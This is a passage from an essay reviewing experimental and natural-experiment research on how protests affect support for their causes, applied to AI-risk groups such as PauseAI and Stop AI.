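There are three reasons to be careful about applying this finding to AI, though. The first is that Bashir and colleagues measured people's willingness to change their own habits. Someone who starts composting may worry about turning into a treehugger, but she can tell a pollster that AI companies should stop training larger models without anyone taking her for an activist. The effect might therefore hurt recruitment more than support for the cause.

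The second is that every participant read the whole article, however its writer was described. Outside the experiment, a rally may be the reason people read about the subject at all. Comparing two descriptions of a writer can't show an organiser whether the lost motivation outweighs the extra attention.

The third is that stereotypes of activists vary. A more recent article for SPSP, drawing on work by Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel, argues that some are positive and that movements can use them. The public has hardly had time to form a stereotype of AI protesters, who might end up with the same reputation as climate activists or a better one. PauseAI's decision to borrow Extinction Rebellion's look therefore seems risky, since many people already have opinions about that group.

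### Messages that arrive days or weeks apart

Most of the experiments so far take place in one sitting, but the argument about protest concerns someone who sees a march and hears a scientist a month later. In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed that timing matters. They gave participants the two sides of a court case, varying the time between the sides and the time before asking for an opinion. The first side had the advantage when the second followed immediately and participants gave their opinions a week later. The second side had the advantage when it came a week after the first and participants gave their opinions right away.

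Forgetting can explain both results. People have partly forgotten a message they heard a week ago, so a new one influences them more. If they heard both messages a week ago, they have partly forgotten both, and any initial advantage of the first can show.

*Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), by Dennis Chong and James Druckman, found a similar pattern in political opinion. One of its two experiments used opposing messages about the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001. One stressed protection from terrorism and the other the loss of civil liberties. People who received both at once ended up roughly where they had started, because the messages cancelled out. When days or weeks passed between the messages, most people moved towards whichever they had seen last, because the effect of the earlier one had worn off.

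The exception was people who had formed a definite opinion the first time. To get some participants to do this, Chong and Druckman asked them to rate how far each statement made them support or oppose the law. Others rated only how dynamic the language was, so they could read without taking a position. The first group held on to their initial opinion and gave the later message less weight.

A made-up example shows the difference between the two kinds of audience. Two viewers both rate a pause at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a news report of a blockade lowers both ratings to 40. A calm explanation two weeks later would normally raise anyone's rating by 8 points.

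The first viewer was half watching. Half of her reaction fades each week, so after two weeks her rating has recovered to 47.5, and the explanation raises it to 55.5. Without the blockade, it would have reached 58. The second viewer decided immediately that the whole idea was nonsense. Her rating stays at 40, and she gives the explanation only half its usual weight, so she ends at 44. The same news report lowered the first viewer's final rating by 2.5 points and the second viewer's by 14.

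So Thane's argument is weakest for the people it seems to describe, those who glance at a crowd and walk on. It is stronger for people who form opinions for a living, such as journalists and legislators' staff. But Mann and Ferguson found that a gut reaction reverses only if people think about the new information, and journalists and staff are also the most likely to do that. Thinking hard seems to make an early opinion both more stable and possible to reverse, so whether they change their minds depends largely on whether the later explanation gives them a reason to reconsider what they saw.

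The fading of earlier messages can also hurt campaigners, because calm explanations fade too. If the last thing most people hear before an election or a vote in Congress is an advertisement from an AI company, it may not matter much whether a protester or a professor first told them about the risk of extinction.

Druckman and Toby Bolsen's *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011) is closer to AI in its subject, and its findings are less reassuring. They studied opinions about genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, microscopic tubes with possible uses in energy and electronics. Adding facts to an argument made it little more persuasive, and once people had formed a clear opinion, they interpreted new facts to fit it.

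Asch's explanation would predict this, since on his account the early opinion changes what later information means. If an AI company reports that its model deceived its testers, someone already worried would see a warning, but someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy might see a company boasting about how clever its product is. Much of the evidence on existential risk from AI is open to both readings, so early opinions could matter more here than on subjects where the facts are easier to interpret.

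But this mechanism is not specific to protest. An early opinion formed from an advertisement, a film or a chatbot that helped with homework would affect how people interpret later facts just as much. Without protests, people will still get their first impression from somewhere, and that impression could easily make the risk sound silly.

### What would show that a protest blocks persuasion

These experiments make it plausible that a protest could spoil some later attempts at persuasion, but not likely for most of the audience. The burglar, the adviser and John are individuals, whereas a passer-by has to form separate opinions of a group and of an argument. Three days is a long follow-up in this work, and a few weeks is exceptional. Field evidence is rarer still, although negative effects did fade after animal rights activists disrupted the Grand National, a British horse race, in 2023. The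 experiments also require participants to take in the first message, whereas many people who walk past thirty protesters with placards will soon forget them and have no lasting impression that could block later persuasion.

No published experiment appears to test directly whether first impressions last in the case of AI. The study by Bashir and colleagues came closest, but its participants learned about the activist and read the argument in the same sitting, so it can't show whether their impressions lasted.

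A proper test would need at least four groups, drawn at random from people who know little about existential risk from AI. Two groups would watch a news report of a protest and two would watch something unrelated. Two weeks later, one group from each pair would read a calm explanation of the risk. The researchers would then ask all four groups whether they support a pause in AI development, and ask again some weeks later. The invented percentages below show three possible results.

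| First report | Support for a pause without the explanation | Support after the explanation | Gain from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 30% | 42% | 12 points |
| Protest, which leaves a bad impression but blocks nothing | 27% | 39% | 12 points |
| Protest, which blocks persuasion | 27% | 30% | 3 points |
| Protest, which persuades people by itself | 40% | 43% | 3 points |

In the second row, the protest does some harm, but people remain as open to the explanation as anyone else. Only the third row supports the claim that the protest makes them less open to it. In the last row, the explanation adds little because the protest has already won over most of the people the explanation would have persuaded, and final support is higher than without the protest. Evidence of blocking would therefore have to include both a smaller gain from the explanation and lower final support.

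The researchers would also want a group that read the explanation first and saw the protest later. If those people ended up just as unsupportive, the problem would be the protest itself, whenever people saw it. That would much weaken the case for Thane's advice to persuade people privately before marching.

Such a study would have to be large, because it compares two differences, each with its own margin of error. With 500 people in each of the four groups, the nine-point difference between a gain of 12 points and a gain of 3 would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. A small experiment that found no blocking would be only weak evidence that blocking doesn't occur.

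It would also help to let participants choose whether to read the explanation. A bad impression could do most of its harm by putting people off listening at all, and an experiment that shows everyone the text would miss this. Researchers could send the explanation as an optional link and count how many people in each group open it. If people who had seen the protest opened it less often, the protest would have shrunk the campaigners' audience, even if those who opened it found it just as convincing.

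## Experiments that show people reports of protests

Researchers have often run a shorter version of that study for other causes. They write two or more versions of a news report about the same group making the same demand, and change one feature, usually the protesters' tactics. Participants read one version and then rate the group and the cause separately.

Some of these experiments include a control group that reads about no protest, but many only compare one kind of protest with another. Without a control group, an experiment can't show whether a protest caused backlash. If people who read about a blockade support the cause less than people who read about a march, the blockade may have reduced support, or it may have increased it by less than the march did.

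### The activist's dilemma

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), the best-known work on the question, reports six experiments on "extreme protest", meaning action that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. This includes violence, but also blocking a road or an office door. Feinberg, a social psychologist at the University of Toronto, took up the subject after protesters blocked his way across the Berkeley campus. He agreed with their cause but struggled to sympathise with them afterwards, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review.

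The 3,399 Americans in the six experiments read about animal rights, Black Lives Matter, anti-abortion and anti-Trump activists. In all six, participants supported a movement less when its tactics were more extreme, and in five they also agreed less with its central cause. Their politics and earlier views on the issue made little difference. For example, conservatives were less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals were less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who stopped carloads of his supporters from reaching a campaign event. Feinberg told Dolan (2020), in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*, that extreme protests against Trump left people more willing to support him.

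Feinberg and his co-authors think the damage occurs because observers identify less with the protesters, meaning they see them less as people like themselves. The last three experiments tested a longer chain, in which observers judge the action immoral, so they feel less emotional connection to the movement, and therefore identify with it less and support it less. The answers were consistent with this order. But the researchers randomised only the tactics, and they measured identification in the same sitting as support. The answers could be much the same if people first decided against the movement and then said they had nothing in common with its members.

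Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma* argues that the tactics most likely to get a movement noticed are also likely to make it unpopular. Activists may not realise this. In the paper's pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least "somewhat willing" to take extreme action, and they expected it to increase popular support. Stop AI may not be making that mistake, since it says the main purpose of its blockades is to raise awareness. It could accept all of the paper's results and still think that raising awareness is worth losing some popular support.

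### Violent and nonviolent protest

The meta-analysis *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) averages the results of many experiments on how outsiders respond to violent and nonviolent movements. Reports of nonviolent action raised support for the cause by 0.25 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). With an effect of that size, about 60% of the people who read about nonviolent action would support the cause more than the average person who did not, compared with 50% if the reports had no effect.

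For violent action, the estimate was a fall of 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.12. So reports of violence may not have turned the average reader against the cause, but only failed to win the support that a nonviolent movement would have gained. Averages like these also depend on how many unpublished experiments the reviewers can find, because journals prefer clear results and experiments that show no effect often go unpublished.

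The preference for nonviolence holds well beyond the United States. Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* reports a 2019 survey experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. People supported a movement much more when its tactics were nonviolent than when they were violent. They preferred nonviolence mostly because they thought it was morally right, and much less because they thought it would work. This fits Feinberg's account, in which moral judgement also plays a part. It is also a problem for anyone who defends harsh tactics by their results, as Stop AI does.

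But PauseAI's marches and Stop AI's sit-ins would probably both count as nonviolent, so the experiments on disruptive protest are more useful here than comparisons between violent and nonviolent movements.

### When only the activists lose support

Later experiments on climate protest have mostly confirmed that disruption makes activists unpopular. They are much less clear that the cause suffers with them.

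Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Jarren Nylund, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 people in Britain. Some participants read about a peaceful rally with placards, and others read about activists who blockaded a property and spray-painted it. The target was either the headquarters of a fossil fuel company or a place open to shoppers.

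In both studies, people thought the blockaders more immoral, identified with them less and supported their group less. In the British study, which included detailed questions about climate change, readers of the blockade report were more concerned about it than readers of the rally report, and more inclined to do something about it. Nylund found no fall in support for the wider climate cause. The choice of target made no difference, which surprised the researchers. Participants may have seen oil company employees as ordinary people too. If this result carries over to AI, a blockade outside OpenAI would draw almost as much disapproval as one elsewhere.

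*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* (Vandeweerdt) gives preliminary results from a larger British experiment that used real news. The researchers collected every mainstream press article about a disruptive environmental protest over the two years to October 2025, then drew 100 at random, giving more widely read articles a higher chance of selection. Just Stop Oil, the group that campaigned against new oil and gas projects, dominates the sample. The researchers showed each article to about 26 people and compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who read no article.

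The share of people who named the environment among the country's top problems rose by 13 points from 13%. Support for a set of environmental policies, such as ending the sale of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035, rose by 3 points from 47%. The share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5 points from 54%. Concern about climate change and intentions to act, which both rose in Nylund's study, did not measurably change.

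The rise in policy support is the most important of these results but also the least certain. A simple comparison between groups of this size has a margin of error of about four points, so a three-point rise presumably counts as reliable only after some statistical adjustment. Vandeweerdt and a co-author lean towards seeing the activism as beneficial overall. Of twelve colleagues they asked, six thought the policy result mattered more than the identity result, one thought the opposite, and five thought it was too uncertain to say.

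Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, gave 2,856 Americans an article about a protest against offshore drilling. Some read about a legal march, and others about civil disobedience that ended in arrests. Support for the activists was clearly higher among those who read about the march, but opinions about drilling hardly differed. The data were about eight times as likely if the tactic had no effect on those opinions as if it had some effect. Participants could also give part of a possible $100 prize to a climate charity, and those who read about the march gave slightly more.

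| Experiment | What it compares | The activists | The cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues, several movements | More and less extreme protest | Less support in all six experiments | Less support in five of six |
| Nylund's British study, in Anthropocene Magazine | Blockade with spray paint and peaceful rally | Less support | More concern, no fall in support |
| Vandeweerdt, Britain | Article about disruption and no article | Fewer people call themselves environmentalists | Slightly more support for policies |
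| Dablander and colleagues, United States | Civil disobedience and legal march | Less support | No difference on drilling, slightly smaller donations |

Some climate studies found a stronger backlash. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that extreme tactics lowered support for both the movement and policies against climate change. In Danish research that Vandeweerdt described to the University of Copenhagen (2025), people who saw activists block a road to protest against new motorways became more likely to support building them. Participants generally ranked climate change as a more important issue after seeing coverage of disruptive protests, but some turned against the protesters' specific demands.

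### Why the cause suffers in some experiments

Nylund suggests that most people already consider climate change urgent, so they can dislike the activists and still support action. Similarly, according to the Stanford account of Feinberg's work, one extreme protest is unlikely to change people's minds about a moral question they have argued over for decades, such as abortion.

If this is right, it counts against disruptive protest about AI. Viewers who have known about climate change for twenty years can easily think that the activists are fools and still believe the problem is real, but viewers who first hear of existential risk from AI because somebody has chained a door shut have no opinion of the problem separate from their opinion of the protesters.

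However, *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, an observational study of Germany, reports that protests seemed to raise concern most when the public was not yet widely aware of the consequences of climate change. It found no sign that confrontational protests lowered concern. The larger effect early on makes sense if new issues gain the most from attention. Protests can shift people without settled opinions further in either direction, but the settled-opinion theory explains only why their concern might fall.

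Differences in question wording probably explain some of the disagreement too. Researchers use "the cause" to mean general concern about a problem, policies that would address it, or the protesters' exact demand. The Danish motorway result suggests that the exact demand is the most likely to lose support. When protesters block a road to stop a motorway, people associate the annoyance with that demand, while the publicity helps the wider issue. The policies in Vandeweerdt's British study differed somewhat from Just Stop Oil's own demands, which may be why support for them rose.

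For AI, this would mean that a blockade could increase support for regulation but reduce support for a pause. An organiser who wants any action on AI could accept that result, but not one who thinks only a pause will prevent extinction. A poll that asked only whether AI "needs more regulation" would not show the fall in support for a pause.

The studies also differ in how familiar the protest groups were. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) point out in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* that experiments that find harm have mostly used invented groups, while studies that find no harm, or a benefit, more often involve real ones. People may react mainly with annoyance when they first encounter a group, then get used to it. British readers had years to get used to Just Stop Oil before Vandeweerdt's experiment. Hardly anyone has had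 time to get used to Stop AI, so the invented groups are the better comparison in this respect, at least for Stop AI's first appearances in the news.

Disruptive protests for animal rights may do harm that later fades. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports an experiment with 4,757 people in which disruptive protests, such as blockades of KFC drive-throughs, could worsen attitudes towards animals and lower support for changing how society treats them. The researchers deliberately recruited people with above-average concern for animals, and they expect that a representative sample would have reacted worse. They also cite their other research, in which the initial damage did not last, but they still worry that frequent protests of the less popular kinds could cause losses that build up.

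The experiments give good grounds to expect that disruption will reduce support for an AI group that uses it. It is much less certain that disruption will also reduce support for the cause, and the demand for a pause seems more likely to lose support than concern about AI in general. The experiments provide less evidence against lawful protest, since in most of them the march or rally does better than the disruptive version.

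### Radical groups and their moderate neighbours

Even if Stop AI makes itself unpopular, it might help PauseAI by making PauseAI look reasonable. Leicht expects it to hurt PauseAI instead, because he doubts the public can tell such groups apart. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the radical flank effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people. The experiments separated radical tactics from radical demands, which usually occur together in real movements.

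In the climate experiment, participants first read about a group called Climate Action Today. The group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Each participant was randomly assigned to read one of the four combinations of goal and tactics. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbies, organises petitions and holds peaceful demonstrations. The figures below are average support for Global Warming Warning on a 100-point scale.

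| What Climate Action Today demands | It marches peacefully | It damages property and attacks cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 | 5.1 |
| An end to fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 | 2.6 |

Violent tactics by the radical group therefore raised support for the peaceful, moderate group. Across both rows, the gain was about four points, or a seventh of a standard deviation, and the animal rights experiment found a gain of the same size in standard deviations. Participants who read about the violent tactics also rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical, although its description had not changed. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. The radical group's demands made no reliable difference to support for the moderate group.

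In both experiments, the gain was smaller when the radical group also had radical demands. The difference was not statistically significant in either experiment, so it could be due to chance. It still deserves a follow-up, because Stop AI combines disruptive tactics with a demand to destroy existing models.

A radical group's demands can greatly affect its own support. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the radical group fell from 3.94 to 2.99 when its tactics were radical, and from 4.46 to 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animals instead of improving farms. The radical demand reduced support about twice as much as the radical tactics, even though those tactics included dousing streets and delivery trucks with blood and entrails. If AI is similar, Stop AI may lose more support from its demands than from its sit-ins.

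The experiments favoured contrast because participants read about two groups with different names, one straight after the other, and could hardly confuse them. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that with more time between the descriptions, people might think less of the moderates because they dislike the radicals. Opponents could also try to persuade the public that the groups are one. Leicht describes that situation, which these experiments didn't test. No participant read about the peaceful group alone, so the results can't show that a movement is better off with radicals than without them. A sit-in is also much milder than throwing stones and bottles, so there may be too little contrast for PauseAI to benefit.

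Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, used fake newspaper articles and found a less consistent pattern. In Britain, 485 people read about a campaign over sustainable food at a university, and the presence of radicals raised support for the moderates. In the United States, 455 people read about a campaign against fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. There, the presence of radicals neither raised nor lowered support for the moderates, but it lowered support for the radicals themselves.

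Mayrhofer and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments about two climate groups. Fridays for Future mostly holds authorised demonstrations, while Last Generation mostly blocked traffic. When coverage of Last Generation rose, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Comments also became more favourable in left-leaning outlets, but less favourable in right-leaning ones. These patterns did not persist over longer periods. People who comment on news articles are not a representative sample of the public, but the political split should worry anyone who wants to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue.

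Leicht also fears for the reputation of experts, but Dablander's experiment is somewhat reassuring. In some versions of the drilling article, an invented environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, endorsed the protest or took part in it. This did not lower trust in environmental scientists generally. The evidence about trust in Fraser himself was weaker, but if anything people trusted him more when he joined in. His presence did not make the activists more popular. Americans have firm opinions of climate scientists, largely along party lines, but hardly any of AI safety researchers, so the reputation of AI safety researchers may be easier to damage and also easier to build.

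### What makes a demonstration persuasive

Most AI protests are lawful, so their organisers need to know what makes one lawful march more effective than another. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that demonstrators impress people by displaying four things: worthiness (orderly, respectable behaviour), unity, numbers and commitment. The political scientist Ruud Wouters tested this in *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019) by showing citizens television news reports of demonstrations that varied in these four features and in the diversity of the crowd. Orderly, united and diverse crowds won more support from viewers. Identification with the protesters seems to matter here too, since viewers are more likely to find somebody like themselves in a diverse crowd.

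Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave had already tried the method on politicians. For *Demonstrating Power* (2017), they showed Belgian members of national and regional parliaments reports of a demonstration, varying Tilly's four features. Numbers and unity persuaded the politicians most. Politicians can learn much more about what voters want from a crowd's size and unity than from its good manners. The politicians' existing opinions mattered a great deal, but the features of the protest had an additional effect.

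PauseAI's code of conduct keeps its protests orderly, which may help win public support. But it doesn't increase turnout, and a few dozen people in San Francisco are a weak signal to a legislator. The London march of February 2026 was larger and more diverse, but it presented politicians with several demands instead of a single clear one. The experiments don't measure how a bigger crowd trades off against a more united one, but they do suggest that a coalition march should agree on one demand that everyone present is willing to put on a placard.

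### Hostile news coverage

*Do Words Matter* (Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,907 people in Britain. Participants earned up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of numbers. They then read one of four reports, which described climate activists using either moderate or radical tactics, in either a neutral or a negative tone, and decided how much of their earnings to give to a climate charity.

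After adjusting for people's background and values, the researchers estimate that readers of the neutral reports gave 22.9% of their earnings and readers of the negative reports gave 20.2%. The difference is about five pence on £2, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The protesters' tactics made even less difference, with readers giving 22.1% after moderate action and 20.9% after radical action. The experiment could easily have failed to detect an effect of under four percentage points, so small losses in donations remain possible.

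Opinions of the activists changed more. On a 100-point scale of how acceptable their behaviour was, the journalist's negative tone lowered the activists' rating by about 5 points, and their own radical tactics lowered it by about 15. Even the moderate activists averaged only 57.5, which suggests that many readers have doubts about protest of any kind.

This experiment varied how hostile a report was, which differs slightly from whether it focuses on disorder or on demands, since a hostile article can still explain what the protesters want. The researchers came closest to testing the effect of that focus when they asked some participants to write about why the activists acted as they did, and others to write about how they acted. Thinking about the reasons did not increase donations or soften the response to radical tactics. Feinberg and his co-authors had suggested that disruptive protesters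 should explain their reasons, for instance on signs that convey the urgency of the cause. That may still be good advice, but this result gives little reason to expect a sign to offset people's reaction to a blocked road.

### Forced exposure and quick answers

The most serious weakness of this research is that every participant has to read the report. Outside an experiment, most people never hear of a small march, while a blockade may lead the evening news. A disruptive protest may therefore do more good in total even if it does less good per viewer. Ozden, who co-wrote Social Change Lab's review of protest outcomes, argues that Feinberg's experiments remove the main advantage of disruptive protest by giving disruptive and moderate protests the same audience.

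Ozden's argument works only if a protest's effect per viewer is positive compared with no protest at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a march reaches 10,000 people and wins over 3 in every 100, while a blockade reaches 500,000 and wins over 1 in every 100. The march gains 300 supporters and the blockade 5,000. But if the blockade instead loses 1 in every 100, the cause loses 5,000 supporters, which is worse than not protesting. Vandeweerdt's study is the most useful of these experiments to an organiser, despite its uncertainty, because it includes a comparison with people who read nothing.

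Experiments that show every participant a report of a protest miss another benefit of protest when the cause is new. Everyone in a climate experiment already knows about climate change, but many people who read about an AI protest would be learning for the first time that anyone fears extinction from AI. An experiment that compared reports of a blockade and a march would not detect this benefit, because both reports would tell participants about that fear.

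Participants also read the reports more closely than people usually read the news. Dablander and his co-authors asked people at the end what type of protest they had read about, and excluded 274 who answered wrongly. This makes sense for measuring how a report affects people who took it in. But people who only skim the headline can still vote, and they may remember the disruption without the reason for it.

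In almost all of the experiments, people see one report and answer questions immediately. Vandeweerdt compares the effect of an article to a raindrop, since many small effects could accumulate or each could fade before the next article appears. Experiments done in a single sitting can't show which happens, and surveys taken around Just Stop Oil's real campaigns are a better guide to repeated exposure. The experiments also leave out what happens next at the protest. According to Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren’t The Same*, Feinberg and his co-authors accept that public opinion may turn in the protesters' favour if the state represses them violently, even when their tactics were extreme.

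Finally, people can tick a box saying they support a pause without giving anything up. The donations in the drilling experiment and in *Do Words Matter* are a better test, because people gave up money or the chance of it. In both cases, the choice of tactic made little or no difference to how much they gave. But giving a few pence to a climate charity is still very different from writing to a legislator or voting. A person can also resent a group, give nothing, and later back the policy it wanted when a politician she trusts proposes it.

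## Natural experiments on how large protests changed votes and opinion

Changing votes is a harder test for a protest than changing answers to a questionnaire. Comparing election results in places that had large protests with results in places that had small ones or none doesn't show whether the protests changed votes, because people march in the greatest numbers where they already agree with the cause. If support is rising in a city, that city will probably have both a bigger march and a better election result, even if the march changed nobody's vote. Researchers can adjust for past elections, income and race, but not for a change in public mood that nobody measured.

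### Votes lost to a wet afternoon

Researchers can use rain to get around this problem. Suppose two counties have similar voters and equally rainy springs, but on the day of a national protest it rains in only one of them. That county has a smaller protest for a reason unrelated to its politics, so if the two later vote differently, the difference in protest size may be the cause. Two counties are too few to show this, but researchers can compare thousands.

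*Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to the Tea Party, an American movement against taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for income tax returns, the movement held rallies in more than 500 places, and between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended in total. The study counted a county as wet if it got at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day, as 588 of the 2,758 counties did. It also adjusted for how often it usually rains in each county in April, since rainy regions may differ politically from dry ones.

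Rain cut attendance by 0.082% of a county's population. The average was 0.16%, so bad weather roughly halved the turnout. In the elections to the House of Representatives in November 2010, Republicans received fewer votes in the counties that had been wet on the day of the rallies, and the shortfall was 1.04% of the population. In a county of 100,000 people, that means 82 fewer protesters in 2009 and 1,040 fewer Republican votes a year and a half later. Dividing one by the other gives the number of votes per protester:

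1,040 ÷ 82 ≈ 12.7

The paper's own figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 12.59, with a standard error of 4.21. A standard error measures how far off an estimate could be by chance. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so here it could be as low as about 4 or as high as about 21.

The estimate of votes per protester also depends on how accurately the crowds were counted. The researchers averaged three sources that often disagreed. When they instead used the highest count for each place, rain appeared to cut attendance by 0.17% of the population, and the same division would give only about six votes per protester. Their estimate for the whole country, 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes, works out to about seven votes per protester.

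The rain-based estimate of the effect per protester is also oddly larger than the estimate from simply comparing large and small rallies. If protests tend to happen where support is already rising, the simple comparison should overstate the effect. Madestam and his colleagues suggest that errors in the crowd counts lower the estimate from the simple comparison. They also point out that the rain method measures only the influence of people who stay at home when it rains. These people may be more moderate than those who march in any weather, and perhaps more persuasive to their neighbours.

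I would put more trust in the 1.04% than in the 12.6 votes, because the first figure doesn't depend on crowd counts at all.

### Did the rain do anything else?

Rain falls on whole regions at once, so a storm might cover a hundred neighbouring counties that were all drifting towards the Democrats anyway. Those counties would give the researcher something closer to one piece of evidence than a hundred. *Spurious Weather Effects* shows that standard statistical tests can produce false positives up to 99% of the time in simulations where rain has no effect on the outcome.

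To check for this, researchers can repeat the analysis using rain on days when there was no protest, called placebo dates. If rain on an arbitrary day in April 1993 predicts Republican votes in 2010 as well as rain on the day of the rallies does, the result reflects regional differences and not the protest. Madestam and colleagues tried this with dates from 1980 to 2008, and no date had as large an overall effect as 15 April 2009. Rain on the day of the rallies also did not predict votes in the 2008 election, before the Tea Party existed.

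Michael Dickens, who reviewed the natural experiments on protest for the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, found these checks mostly convincing. But for some outcomes, the placebo dates matched the real date slightly more often than they should have, so the paper's results are probably a little less certain than reported. Dickens disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work.

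A broader criticism is that these studies assume rain changed votes only by changing the protest, when it may also have changed them in other ways. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 possible violations of that assumption in research that uses weather this way. (*Piranhas in the rain* (2020) discussed an earlier draft that listed 137.) He reasons that an effect of rain found in one study can cast doubt on another. Suppose one economist uses rain to study how protests affect votes, and another uses it to study how watching television affects mood. If mood also affects votes, the first economist can't be sure that the protest changed the votes. According to the political science site PoliSciData, Mellon calculated that these other effects of rain could plausibly be large enough to overturn many published results.

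This is a good reason to distrust rain studies in general, but it weakens the Tea Party result less than it weakens most others. Rain on one day in April has few obvious ways to affect an election nineteen months later, and if rain generally affected votes for reasons unrelated to the rallies, rain on the placebo dates should have affected them too. That leaves effects specific to the day of the rallies. As the researchers acknowledge, rain may have made the rallies less enjoyable for those who went, or discouraged reporters from covering them. These would still be effects of the protest, though not of attendance, so they are another reason to doubt the figure of 12.6 votes per protester but not much reason to doubt that the rallies mattered.

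### Turning out supporters or changing minds

The extra Republican votes could have come from Democrats who changed their minds or from people who would otherwise have stayed at home. If the rallies had mainly converted Democrats, the Democratic vote should have fallen where the weather was dry, but it hardly changed. Dickens concludes that the rallies raised turnout but didn't make voters switch. However, the estimate is too rough to settle the matter, since it is compatible with each protester reducing the Democratic vote by about six or increasing it by about ten.

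Madestam and colleagues think the rallies did change opinions, based on a national survey of about 1,100 people from October 2010. In districts that had been dry, strong support for the Tea Party was 5.7 points higher, against an average of 12%, and opposition to raising taxes on incomes above $250,000 was 5.8 points higher. People there also said they were more likely to vote. These findings fit with Dickens's reading if most of the people who moved were already on the right. For example, an occasional voter who always votes Republican can become angrier about taxes and vote more often without having switched sides.

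The rallies also built up the movement's local organisation. Counties with dry weather on the day of the rallies had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers in 2010 and gave around 15% more to one of the movement's political funds. Their rallies on the same date the next year drew an extra 0.065% of the population, compared with an average attendance of 0.07%. Where it rained, a local paper ran about one fewer article that week, but the gap then closed except around a few big dates for the movement. The researchers believe that people met at the rallies, formed local groups and then recruited their neighbours.

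Members of Congress responded as well. In 2010, representatives from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote, out of 24 that a conservative lobby group tracked, than those from wet districts. Democratic incumbents in dry districts were 9 points more likely to retire. This is some of the best evidence that protest can change what lawmakers do. The effect was slightly larger in the second year than in the first, which suggests that Leicht's theory, that politicians treat a few thousand activists as a sample of millions of voters, is not a full explanation. If it were, the effect should have faded as politicians learned from polls and letters what their voters really thought.

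### The Women's March and Earth Day

Larreboure and González (2021) studied the Women's March of January 2017, when millions of people protested the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. Rain did not predict attendance, so the researchers used a statistical procedure to choose a combination of weather conditions that did. They found that larger marches raised both turnout in the 2018 elections and the vote share of female candidates in both parties. The result is plausible, but choosing among many weather variables makes a good fit by chance more likely. Dickens also noticed that the text and the tables give slightly different figures for the main effect.

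The effect of the first Earth Day seems to have lasted much longer. On 22 April 1970, Americans held environmental demonstrations and teach-ins across the country. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, compared places where it rained that day with places where it didn't. In surveys from 1977 to 1993, people from the dry places were more supportive of the environment, but the difference was clear only among those who had been young in 1970. For the whole population, it was small and could be due to chance.

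They also found fewer birth defects in the dry places in the 1980s, perhaps because people there had pressed for less pollution. In a placebo test, rain on other dates predicted neither result. Of the five pollutants the researchers checked, only carbon monoxide clearly fell. I still find it strange that the evidence for fewer birth defects is so much stronger than the evidence for the change in attitudes that supposedly led to them, though this may be because birth records are more complete than surveys.

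Of these cases, Earth Day is the closest to a protest about a new issue. Thane fears that people who first hear of AI risk from a protest will hold a bad impression for years, but children who first heard about pollution around Earth Day seem to have formed a good impression that lasted decades. However, a teach-in at school is a friendlier introduction than a picket line. As with the abolition of slavery, the benefit may also come too slowly to help with AI risk.

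### Black Lives Matter and the riots of the 1960s

In 2020, after a police officer killed George Floyd, Black Lives Matter protests spread to more than a thousand US counties. In *Weather to protest*, Klein Teeselink and Melios used rain to estimate the protests' effect on that year's presidential election. They concluded that the protests increased the Democratic share of the vote, and the latest version of the paper puts the gain at 3.3 points for every 1% of a county's population that protested.

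The placebo dates are a serious problem for this study. In six of the nine other fortnights the researchers tested, rain was also a statistically significant predictor of the election result. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April, almost a month before Floyd's death, had nearly as large an effect as rain during the protests. The researchers suggest that a wet June often follows a wet May, which would make the earlier rain partly a proxy for the later rain. They may be right, but Dickens wasn't persuaded and left the study out of his main calculations.

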